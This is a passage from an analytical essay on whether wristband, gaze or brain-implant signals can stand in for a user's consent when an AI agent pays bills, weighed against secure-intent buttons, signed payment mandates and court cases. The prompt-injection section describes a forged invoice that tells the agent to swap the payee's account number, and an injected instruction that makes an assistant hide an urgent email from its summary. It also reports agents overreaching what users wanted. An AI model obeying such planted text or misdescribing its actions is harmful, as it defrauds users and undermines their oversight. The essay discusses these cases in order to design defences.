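The same reasoning weakens the protection against stolen passwords. A thief who logs in to the agent from another city can send it instructions while the owner sits at home wearing the band. If the agent's server checks only whether the owner is present, the thief's instructions will pass the check.

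A better design would check that the owner is present where and when the instruction is given. The agent could accept instructions from a laptop only if the band was within a few metres, as Apple requires when a watch unlocks a phone, and the wrist was moving in time with the typing. That would stop the thief in another city, but it would provide no evidence that the owner had approved an invoice that arrived after they had gone to bed.

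## Intention: deliberate acts and bodily states

Suppose the owner is awake, wearing the wristband and reading the 4,800-pound invoice on their phone. They may be about to pay it, about to refuse it, or still deciding. The premise about intention requires that they intend the payment to happen and intend to cause it by giving the go-ahead.

Pressing a button to approve a payment is a deliberate act, so someone who doesn't want to pay can leave it unpressed. Being calm, tense or tired is a bodily state, and a person can't easily refuse a payment by raising their heart rate. They would also have no reason to try if they didn't know that the agent was treating calm as consent. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a mental state or a communication, but in either case the device has only sensor readings as evidence.

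*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 papers, has separate categories for how glasses measure or infer the wearer's state and how wearers express their intentions. A system that infers approval from calm treats a measurement of the wearer's state as an expression of intention.

### Why Face ID alone does not pay

An iPhone with Face ID can recognise its owner from a glance, but Apple Pay also needs a double press on the side button. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* explains that a physical link runs from the button to the Secure Enclave, a protected chip that works separately from the phone's main software. Apple designed the link so that even malicious software with full control of the operating system cannot fake the press. On the Vision Pro headset, users double-press the top button. Devices with a fingerprint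 reader need only the fingerprint, since the user already has to touch the reader.

Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* explains the extra step. A user who sees a purchase prompt is already looking at the phone, so Face ID could succeed as soon as the prompt appeared, whether or not the user meant to approve the purchase. An on-screen "Confirm" button would solve that problem, but malware could in theory press it.

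On older iPhones and iPads, people used the home button both to leave an app and to approve purchases by fingerprint. A few scam apps exploited this by showing a surprise purchase prompt, so a user who touched the button to leave could approve the purchase instead. The touch was deliberate, but the user did not mean it as approval. An authorization gesture therefore needs to have only one meaning when the user makes it.

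Secure intent has limits too. The protected link covers the button press, but ordinary software draws the prompt, and Daring Fireball points out that anything on the screen is only as secure as the operating system. Anyone can also press the side button, so the man in Nanning who lifted his ex-girlfriend's eyelids could have pressed such a button himself. A fingerprint reader is better because it takes the identity and the gesture from the same finger, but someone else can still move that finger, as the six-year-old in Arkansas did with her mother's thumb.

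### Looking and choosing

Eye-controlled interfaces have trouble telling deliberate acts from bodily states because people also use their eyes to read. If looking at a button selects it, people can't read its label without selecting it. Robert Jacob described this problem in 1990, and designers call it the Midas touch, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold.

The usual way to keep a glance from counting as a selection is to require a longer look. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with severe paralysis from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He writes and moves a cursor with a brain implant, and can also select on-screen buttons by looking at them for between half a second and a second. To reduce mistakes, the software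 pulls his gaze marker towards the centre of nearby buttons.

After each sentence, he used his gaze or the brain-controlled cursor to rate how accurately the system had decoded it. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button for fewer than 1 per cent of sentences. He produced about 412 sentences on an average day of use, so that would be at most about four wrong presses a day. This error rate hardly matters for ratings, but it would matter if each press approved a payment.

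Requiring a longer look to approve something has a drawback, because careful readers look longest. Someone who stares at an unfamiliar account number may well be suspicious of it. A payment screen should keep the "Pay" button well away from the details, or use gaze only for pointing and require a different signal to confirm.

Brain recordings might help distinguish interest from idle looking. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments that combined eye tracking with EEG (brain activity recorded through electrodes on the scalp) to identify which items on a screen mattered to the user's task. The combination was unreliable after a single look at an item, but it improved as evidence built up over many looks. For instance, when people scanned a mosaic containing two classes of image, a computer could identify which class mattered more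 to them, even though its predictions about single images were often wrong.

This works for image search, where people look at dozens of pictures and a wrong guess does little harm. Users may look at a payment prompt only once. Even a perfect reading would show only that the invoice mattered to the user, and it would matter just as much if they thought it was fraudulent.

### Inner speech and a password

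The case for reading intention is strongest with implants, because surgeons can place the electrodes in motor cortex, which helps produce speech and movement. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether such implants also pick up words that people only imagine. The four participants, including the man in Card and colleagues' study, had lost clear speech through ALS or a stroke.

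The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. Each word produced a similar pattern of brain activity in every condition, though the pattern was weaker when they were not trying to speak. A computer identified the word one woman was hearing 92 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by guessing. A pattern that resembles "yes" may therefore come from someone who has only heard the word.

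Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while the system decoded them in real time. It got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54 per cent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried.

The researchers also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes in a grid, with no instruction to count in words, and the numbers the system decoded tended to rise as they counted. In another test, the researchers asked them to think about things such as song lyrics, and the system decoded an average of about 22 words per prompt for one participant and 9 for the other. When the instruction was "clear your mind", it still decoded about 6 and 5 words, respectively.

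Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, and they describe most of the output as gibberish. An always-on decoder may still produce words when the user isn't trying to say anything, which is a problem if one of those words can authorize a payment.

The researchers tested two ways to keep private thoughts out of the output. In one, they trained a system that decodes attempted speech to treat imagined sentences as silence. This is possible partly because overall brain activity differs between attempted and imagined speech, a difference they call the "motor-intent dimension". In tests on recorded data, the method suppressed imagined speech and had little effect on how well the system decoded attempted speech.

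Researchers used a password to control a system that decodes imagined speech. The system produced no output until the user imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because people rarely say it. One participant tested it on 40 sentences, each once with the password and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials, or 98.75 per cent.

Imagining the password is somewhat like pressing Apple's side button. It is an act with a single purpose, and a user who wants to keep their thoughts private can choose not to do it. But 40 trials without the password are too few to rule out a false-unlock rate of several per cent, and in those trials the participant was imagining set sentences, a much narrower test than a day of ordinary thinking. Hearing a word and imagining it produce similar patterns, so researchers should also test whether hearing the password,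 the title of a well-known film, unlocks the system.

The system can unlock correctly and still decode the next sentence incorrectly. After the password, it got 43 per cent of words wrong, even with a 50-word vocabulary. A user could deliberately unlock it to pay one bill, and it could decode an instruction to pay a different one.

"Intent" also has a narrow meaning in this research, and measuring it does not show whether a person means to take an action such as paying a supplier. The motor-intent dimension separates trying to speak from imagining speech. *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals* defines intention as the moment when someone becomes aware of wanting to reach for something.

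### Movements that people cancel

EEG often shows a slow change called the readiness potential, which can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues showed in 2016 that people can change their minds after it starts, so it is not a reliable early "yes".

Blankertz, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues describe the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten volunteers won a point if they pressed a foot button while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first, the computer turned the light red at random times, and the volunteers won about two-thirds of the rounds. The researchers then trained the computer to recognise each volunteer's readiness potential and turn the light red when it predicted a press. After that, the volunteers won about a third of the rounds.

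People could still avoid many of the losses. If the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, they could usually cancel without visibly moving. If it changed later, they started to move but sometimes stopped before pressing the button. *Probing for Intentions* describes another method that puts the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

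When a volunteer did not move after a red light, they might have cancelled a press, or the computer might have wrongly predicted one. The researchers found a separate brain signal of movement preparation in these rounds, so at least some were probably real cancellations.

A system that paid as soon as it detected a readiness potential would therefore charge some people who were about to change their minds. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that no critical action should be triggered this way, because the user loses the chance to reconsider. Acting a fraction of a second sooner rarely matters for a payment, but it can for braking. The same researchers note that detecting a driver's intention to brake from brain and muscle signals could save about 130 milliseconds, which shortens the stopping distance by 3.66 metres at 100 kilometres an hour.

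The signal would also be a poor guide to what the person wants. *Free Will and Neuroscience* notes that the computer in the duel predicted whether and when people would move, but not what they would do. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, some recent experiments suggest that the readiness potential appears before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones. Choosing when to press a foot button in a game is arbitrary, but deciding to send someone 4,800 pounds should involve more thought, so the signal may not appear before that decision.

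### Error signals

Another approach is to look for signs that the user objects. When people notice a mistake, their EEG often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Human in the collaborative loop* describes using known EEG signatures of error as a common way to train brain-machine interfaces. In principle, a robot could reach for a cup, detect from the user's brain activity that it had chosen the wrong one, and learn from this without the user doing anything.

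A robot can learn from hundreds of attempts, so a few misread signals need not matter much. An agent could also usefully respond to an error signal by pausing a payment and asking the user about it, since a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

An agent should not treat the absence of an error signal as approval, though. A user who has never seen the forged invoice has nothing to react to, and neither does one who has read it and believed it.

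### When the AI helps decode the wish

EEG signals are weak and noisy, so engineers have started adding AI "copilots" that guess what the user is trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test in which four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down, used an EEG cap to move a cursor to targets and control a robotic arm. An AI system with a camera inferred their goals and helped guide the movements.

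All four participants were faster with the copilot. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the rate of reaching cursor targets rose 2.1-fold for the participants without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralysed man. He could not finish the robotic-arm task without the copilot, but with it he moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes.

Copilots will probably take on more of the work. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the UCLA researchers expects more general AI models to be much better at inferring intent. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes systems in which the user may steer a robot directly or only name a goal, and reports that giving the robot more autonomy can greatly reduce the user's workload.

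The UCLA researchers assigned the tasks, so they could check whether each block ended up in the right place. When someone uses a copilot to run their own affairs, only they know what they wanted. Nagarajan (2026) points out in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a robotic arm may reach its target because the AI did most of the steering, which improves the score but leaves it unclear how much control the user had. Similarly, a language model can turn weak brain signals into a fluent sentence that the user did not mean.

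For approvals, this creates a circularity that a little arithmetic makes clear. A decoder that combines brain signals with an AI's expectations can use Bayes' rule:

$$\text{final odds}=\text{strength of the brain signal}\times\text{odds expected beforehand}$$

Suppose the agent estimates a 95 per cent chance that the user wants to pay the invoice, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then records a weak brain signal that is twice as likely if the user means "yes" as if they mean "no". The odds rise to 38 to 1, which is a 97 per cent chance of "yes".

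If the brain signal points just as strongly to "no", the final odds of "yes" are 9.5 to 1, and the system is still 90 per cent sure that the user said "yes". The agent's log would record a confident approval, even though the only evidence from the user pointed to a refusal. The agent proposed the payment because it predicted that the user would want it, then counted the same prediction as part of the user's answer.

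AI can still help with decoding. Card and colleagues' system uses a language model to choose between possible sentences, and the user can see the result and correct it. But when the system decodes the answer to an approval request, it should leave out the agent's prediction of that answer. If the system starts with even odds, the weak "yes" in the example gives only a 67 per cent probability that the user meant yes, and the agent should ask again.

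Kunz and colleagues built the language model for the password test from two copies of the same sentences, one with the password and one without, so the model did not favour either. In the counting test, they used a model that predicted each number independently, so it could not produce a rising sequence just because numbers usually come in order.

A system that learns from its user can also adapt to short-term signs of success, such as quick acceptance, while moving away from what the user wants in the long run. Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting". For example, an agent that learned from how quickly people approved its requests might learn to word them so that people approved without thinking.

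Nagarajan proposes that systems should help quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake. When the stakes are high, they should ask for explicit confirmation, hold back or return control to the user. Nagarajan also suggests replaying the same decoded brain signals with different amounts of AI assistance to measure how much the assistance changes the result. Nagarajan reports no experimental results, but the replay would be a good test for any approval system, because if the same signals became a "yes" only with assistance, the "yes" would have come mostly from the AI.

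Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* that people cannot see how a system interprets their brain signals, and that an AI could steer their choices before they notice. They want designers to build in duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, like those a lawyer owes a client. They also stress that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts. A duty of loyalty would help protect users from a company that profits whenever they consent, but it wouldn't help when a loyal system misreads a refusal.

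### An implant as a way to say yes

None of this is a good reason to reject brain signals altogether. The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He wrote to friends, browsed the internet and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven with a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter.

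At first he clicked by trying to squeeze his right fist, though he later said that he did it by intuition. The click is still deliberate, because he does it to make something happen and can decide not to. Experienced typists likewise mean to type the words although they no longer think about their fingers.

Research on inner speech also supports treating mental commands as acts. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* finds that people show signs of motor preparation before they produce a sound in their heads, much as they do before saying it aloud, and concludes that inner speech may be "a kind of action".

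This man could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, so he could answer without the implant. Someone who has lost those movements may be able to answer only through an implant. If an agent refused neural commands from that person, other people would have to give every approval.

The harder problem is how often the system registers a command the user didn't give. Card and colleagues reduce false clicks by checking seven successive readings, taken 10 milliseconds apart. Their system clicks only if enough of the readings look more like a click than not, and the user can adjust the number required.

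The system makes 100 such decisions a second, and the man used the cursor for about two hours a day, so it made about 726,000 decisions a day. If one decision in 100,000 wrongly produced a click, he would get about seven false clicks a day. That error rate is hypothetical, but it shows why even a tiny error rate per decision can be too high for a system that monitors signals continuously.

Decoded sentences also need checking, because a single wrong word can matter if it is the amount, the payee or a negation such as "don't". In tests where the man repeated set sentences, the best version of the system got more than 99 per cent of words right. In everyday use, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as correct as decoded, corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct, including "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

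A safer design would show the payee and the amount, then accept an answer for only a few seconds. Paying and refusing would need separate commands, and the agent would do nothing if it received no answer. If a false "pay" command occurred during one request in 100, requiring a second, independent confirmation with the same error rate would cut this to one in 10,000. Two neural commands may not be independent, since one fault in the decoder could produce both, so the second confirmation should use another signal, such as gaze if the person can control their eyes. This wouldn't be an unusually strict standard for people with implants, since Apple already asks iPhone owners for both a face scan and a double press of a button to pay.

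## Knowledge: agreeing to a particular action

Someone can press "Pay" deliberately and still be wrong about what they are paying for. The premise about knowledge requires the user to know which action they are approving. A bodily signal can't show that they know this, because it doesn't refer to any particular action. Suppose that at 10.15 the bill-paying agent has three jobs waiting: an electricity bill, a request to delete some old photographs and the 4,800-pound invoice. The wristband takes one heartbeat reading, which applies equally to all three.

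Better sensors would not change this. A British sort code and account number together have 14 digits, allowing 100 trillion combinations, and a pass-or-fail check cannot pick out one of them. A full recording contains much more data, but none of it concerns the account number unless the wearer has seen the number and reacted to it. Something else has to connect the reading to an action, and in LICET the agent does this by telling the server what it proposes to do.

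### Prompt injection with the right person present

Most of the attacks described so far require someone to impersonate the user or use the user's body without permission. Prompt injection only requires the attacker to plant instructions in something the agent will read.

In the invoice example, the fraudster's document could also contain text meant for the agent. If the agent follows it, it replaces the supplier's account number with the fraudster's and asks the server for approval. The wristband then recognises the owner's heartbeat, detects living skin and finds that the wearer is calm. All three results are correct, but the owner is calm because they know nothing about the payment. More accurate biometrics would not prevent the theft and would make it look better authorised.

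An injected instruction can also change what the agent tells the user about an action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition to hijack agents, gives the example of an assistant that checks for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks normal to the user. A user who approves an action based on the agent's description may therefore be approving a different action.

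Some agents have become much harder to hijack. In July 2026, a company hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated check on their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03 per cent with full access. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas real attackers would adapt theirs to the agent they were targeting. A payment system must also handle whichever agent a customer uses. A forged invoice can work without hidden instructions if the agent accepts it as genuine.

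### Tying the approval to what the user saw

The remedy is to show the user the action on a screen that the agent cannot alter, known as a trusted display, and to make the approval valid only for what that screen showed. Apple's protected button link lacks this protection, while OASNT's signed hash of the displayed text provides part of it.

European Union rules have required a similar link for online payments since 2019, with some exemptions. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both. If either one changes, the code becomes invalid. The rules call this dynamic linking. One way to do it is for the payer's device to calculate

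$$c=\text{MAC}_k(\text{amount}\,\|\,\text{payee}\,\|\,n)$$

Here *k* is a secret key that the device shares with the bank, *n* is a number used only once, and MAC is a function whose output nobody can calculate without the key. The bank repeats the calculation on the payment it receives and refuses the payment if the two codes differ.

Like LICET's intent hash, this protects against a switch after the approval, but not against a false invoice before it. Few people remember their suppliers' account numbers, so showing the number may not help much. A warning that the number has changed since the last payment would help the owner far more.

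### What the user signs in AP2 and Verifiable Intent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent apply these ideas to shopping agents. Both companies have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance to develop into standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines what a user has authorized and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it.

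AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two modes. When the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the shop signs a description of it. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on conventional code with no language model. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase and, once the user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, signs two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the goods. The payment mandate goes to the companies handling the money and covers the amount, the payee and the card. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed description, so neither can be used for a different basket.

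In the other mode, the user approves limits and leaves. AP2 gives the example of someone who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent restates the request as it has interpreted it, and the user confirms this with a biometric or other check. The signed limits form an "open" mandate, which names the agent's cryptographic key so that nobody else can use the mandate. When the price falls, the agent signs a "closed" mandate for the purchase and submits both. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the open one and refuse anything outside the limits.

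The limits can cover price, total budget, permitted payees, items, dates and the number of repeat purchases. In one example, the user accepts either red or blue shoes, plus a particular pair of socks. A basket fails if it contains both pairs of shoes or lacks the socks. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts an hour.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), still a draft, builds a similar chain from three signed layers. The first links the user's identity and card to a key on their device and lasts about a year. The user signs the second with that key. If the user has seen the final purchase, this layer contains the exact values and lasts about 15 minutes. If the user is delegating the choice, it contains limits and lasts 24 hours to 30 days. The agent then signs a third layer, lasting about five minutes, for the purchase. According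 to the FIDO Alliance, the biometric step links the person to the instructions they gave.

In both designs, the user authenticates after seeing the terms. When the agent later pays by itself, nobody measures the user's body, and in Verifiable Intent the user's approval may be a month old. This is a much better use of biometrics than a reading taken at the moment of payment, because the fingerprint confirms who agreed to specific written terms. AP2 lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles, a warning about guesses made by language models that applies equally to guesses made from a pulse.

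AP2 also addresses prompt injection more seriously than the biometric proposals do. It is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent it, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. How well that works depends on how specific the limits are. A mandate to "pay supplier invoices up to 5,000 pounds" would let the forged invoice through, while one to "pay these four suppliers at these account numbers" would stop it. AP2 identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and an optional website, which suits online shops, but a mandate for invoices would also have to specify the account number.

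The agent drafts the mandate, so a hijacked agent could propose generous limits or add a payee. The trusted surface would display these changes accurately, but the user would still have to notice them. In Verifiable Intent, computers enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, while descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational. An agent told to buy a racket for under $300 could stay within the enforced limits and still buy the wrong size.

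A signed mandate may also be weaker evidence of the user's agreement than it seems. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandate with its own key, in which case the shop trusts the company's word that the user agreed. This resembles LICET's server-made signature, although AP2 at least requires the company to show the user the terms first.

### One password, many purchases

The closest legal precedents for an approval that covers too much are three cases about purchases in children's mobile games. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought them against Apple, Google and Amazon in 2014. After a parent entered a password, the app store would accept further charges without asking again. This window lasted 15 minutes at Apple and 30 minutes at Google, according to the FTC's complaints. At Amazon, one password entry often authorized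 purchases for the next hour, according to *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*, a summary of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye.

The password proved that the parent had been there, and the parent had meant to approve something. But the parent didn't know about the purchases the child then made by tapping in a game.

Apple and Google settled in 2014, agreeing to refund at least $32.5 million and $19 million respectively. Amazon went to court. It had changed its rules several times, and Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children* reports that in 2012 it began requiring a password, but only for charges of $20 or more. In April 2016, Judge John Coughenour ruled against the company. According to Proskauer (2016), another law firm, he held that billing account holders for children's purchases without the account holders' express informed consent was an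 unfair practice.

US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In passages the FTC quotes from the ruling, the judge rejected Amazon's argument that its generous refunds meant customers had suffered no injury. Many customers had probably never noticed the charges, the judge wrote, and the time others spent getting their money back was a further injury. The judge also rejected the argument that a reasonable customer would have avoided the problem, because the apps were labelled "FREE" and most people did not know that in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them.

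Amazon's third argument, that customers prefer a seamless experience, is also the main argument for passive approval. The judge accepted that customers might prefer one, but found this preference "not incompatible" with asking for their consent. A clear request at the start could even be more seamless than Amazon's unpredictable password prompts.

The FTC won less than it wanted. The court refused to issue an injunction and, according to the news report *Judge* (2016), also rejected the FTC's request for $26.5 million as excessive. Instead, Amazon had to notify affected customers and let them claim refunds. The FTC announced in 2017 that more than $70 million in charges might be eligible for refunds. Critics thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Court Decision Gives FTC Sweeping Discretion to Second-Guess Web Design*, TechFreedom's president, Berin Szóka, predicted that websites would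 become uglier and harder to use. One FTC commissioner had also dissented from the Apple settlement.

These cases were about billing, and users choose to have an agent act for them, while the parents never chose to have their children do so. An informed adult can also decide to leave such a window open. But a wristband that its owner unlocks in the morning and wears for 16 hours opens a window 64 times as long as Apple's. If the owner thinks they have only unlocked a wristband, they are in much the same position as the parents.

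### People stop reading warnings

Defenders of passive approval reply that people who see an explicit prompt often don't know what they are approving either, and the evidence for this is strong.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. This is habituation, a weakening response to something familiar. The researchers attribute it to the brain building a model of the warning and relying on that model, instead of looking properly, when the next warning looks similar.

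They then ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions mobile apps request. By the end, people heeded warnings that stayed the same much less, but they continued to heed warnings at a high rate when the appearance changed, such as with a new colour, a symbol or a small movement. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20 per cent improvement.

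Vance and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. A user who has approved the same supplier's invoice every month may be no better at noticing a new account number.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before. If an agent sends updates all day, users may pay less attention to its payment requests, unless the requests look different or require a different kind of response.

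Attackers can exploit fatigue. In September 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor, who eventually accepted one. Since 2023, Microsoft's authenticator app has made such attacks harder by asking users to approve a request by typing in a number shown on the login screen. This ties the approval to one particular login, and a person who isn't logging in has no number to type.

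### What users of coding agents approve

The most recent figures are for coding agents. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 97 per cent, up from the 93 per cent it reported earlier. Many users also avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

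Fatigue aside, many prompts leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt does not show what the script contains. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026), which even an alert user would struggle to interpret.

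Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what people want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that permission systems should not treat a run of approvals as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A system that inferred a standing preference for approving invoices from a hundred approvals given while tired would misjudge both its permissions and the user's intent.

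### Passive approval or better questions

A rough calculation suggests that a prompt is more informative than a pulse, even when people approve nearly everything. Claude Code's users reject about 3 per cent of ordinary prompts, and Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous ones. If these figures came from the same people, a "no" would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by about 4.5, and a "yes" would multiply them by 0.89. A habitual "yes" is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe. A calm pulse in someone who has not seen the action does not change the odds, and a system that relies on it instead of a prompt loses the occasional "no".

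The failure of prompts is a reason to use automated checks that examine the action, such as Anthropic's, but these can also misjudge consent. In an earlier test, Anthropic's checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" as consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to tidy up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. A successful wristband reading would be more evidence of this kind, and would be easy to mistake for consent because it accompanies every request.

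The stronger conclusion is that agents should ask fewer questions and make each one easier to answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an 84 per cent drop in Claude Code's permission prompts when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from its mistakes. At that rate, a user would see eight prompts instead of 50. The remaining questions could cover whole plans, which Claude Code's users already reject far more often than single commands.

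Letting users write the rules in advance is a less certain solution. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants had written themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. But explicit approval did not work well either, since participants had personally approved most of the overreaching actions. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end, when there may be little left to prevent.

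Jenkins and colleagues argue that oversight requires a person who can understand the situation and has the power to intervene, not just one who is nominally "in the loop". By that standard, the agent could pay familiar bills to familiar accounts without asking. For the 4,800-pound invoice, it should stop and show the old and new account numbers side by side, on a screen it does not control. A fingerprint would be a good way to answer if the user gives one only for unusual payments, because the gesture is then less likely to become automatic. The user still cannot tell from two account numbers which one is genuine, so the screen may be most useful if it suggests calling the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

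## Voluntariness: force, threat and incapacity

Suppose the owner has compared the old and new account numbers and pressed "Pay" with their own finger, because a man standing behind them told them to. They are the enrolled person, the finger is alive, and they know where the money is going. They intend the payment because they hope it will make the man leave. The first five premises are true, but the owner has not consented.

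The voluntariness premise requires the person to be free and able to decide. If someone else presses the person's thumb to a reader, the person has not acted. A threatened person acts, but not freely, and a drugged person may be unable to decide.

### Drugged victims in New York

Between March 2021 and June 2022, a group of men drugged and robbed people they met at gay bars in Manhattan. Riley (2025) reports that they used facial recognition on the victims' phones to access and empty their bank accounts. Two victims, a 25-year-old social worker and a 33-year-old political consultant, died in the spring of 2022. According to DNA Magazine, both had fentanyl, lidocaine and cocaine in their bodies, and prosecutors said the group used the mixture to knock people out.

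A jury convicted three men of murder, robbery and conspiracy. In May 2025 the judge gave them the maximum sentences, which CBS News reports as 40 years to life for two and 20 years to life for the third. Another participant had received eight years that March (Katersky, 2025, *Man sentenced in deadly plot to rob and drug LGBTQ club-goers*).

Prosecutors also described a wider ring that targeted at least 16 people, two of whom were killed, between September 2021 and August 2022. NBC Miami reports that in several of those cases, survivors and relatives believe the robbers unlocked the phones with the victims' faces. A law enforcement source told Fox News that investigators had linked at least 43 incidents to two groups. In the autumn of 2022, three customers of another bar lost between $1,000 and $5,000 each. Police suspected the same method but had arrested nobody when Metro Weekly's *Gay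 Bar Patrons Robbed of Thousands in New York* (2023) appeared. The evidence that face recognition was used is therefore stronger for the first group's crimes than for the others.

LICET might do well here because fentanyl slows breathing, which can push blood oxygen low enough for the server to refuse. Pereira's rule for opioids is based on unusually slow breathing together with warm skin and low variation between heartbeats. But the protocol recommends but doesn't require recording the breathing rate, and a device that leaves it out can't apply the rule. The rule also covers only opioids, and cocaine, a stimulant, may push some of the same signals the other way.

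### Threats, and partners at home

A victim under threat will perform each step for the robbers, so they don't need to impersonate anyone. Brazil had a wave of such crimes after its central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in 2020. Kidnappers held people for a few hours and made them send money from their own phones. Fingerprint checks, face checks and screens that accurately display the payee protect the victim very little in this situation.

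An abusive partner has more time than a kidnapper. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer, Minchala and colleagues, 2018) examined how abusers use technology, drawing on 89 participants, including survivors and the professionals who help them. Many of the attacks needed little technical skill. The paper describes a "UI-bound adversary", someone who is properly logged in and uses the ordinary buttons and menus of the victim's device or account. This person doesn't resemble the intruders that security systems are mostly designed to detect.

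The study predates AI agents, but its findings apply easily to them. A partner may know the passcode, have set up the agent, or have enrolled their own finger on the victim's tablet. The partner can also be in the room when the victim records the calm sessions that LICET later uses for comparison. Pereira calls this baseline self-asserted, meaning that nobody checks the conditions under which the user recorded it. If the victim was afraid during those sessions, the server would treat fear as the victim's normal state and approve requests made in that state.

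### Two men ordered to unlock their phones

American courts have had to decide what, if anything, a person communicates when compelled to give a fingerprint. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases. It applies only when a communication is compelled, incriminating and "testimonial", meaning that it states a fact or discloses information, in words or otherwise. A suspect can therefore refuse to reveal what they know, but usually can't refuse to give blood or stand in a line-up.

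In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Payne* (2024), police in California stopped Payne, who was on parole, handcuffed him and put him in a patrol car. He refused to give his passcode. By his account, which the government accepted for the appeal, an officer then "grabbed [his] thumb and unlocked the phone". The court held that this was not testimonial because it required no "cognitive exertion" from Payne; the officer could have done it even if Payne had been unconscious.

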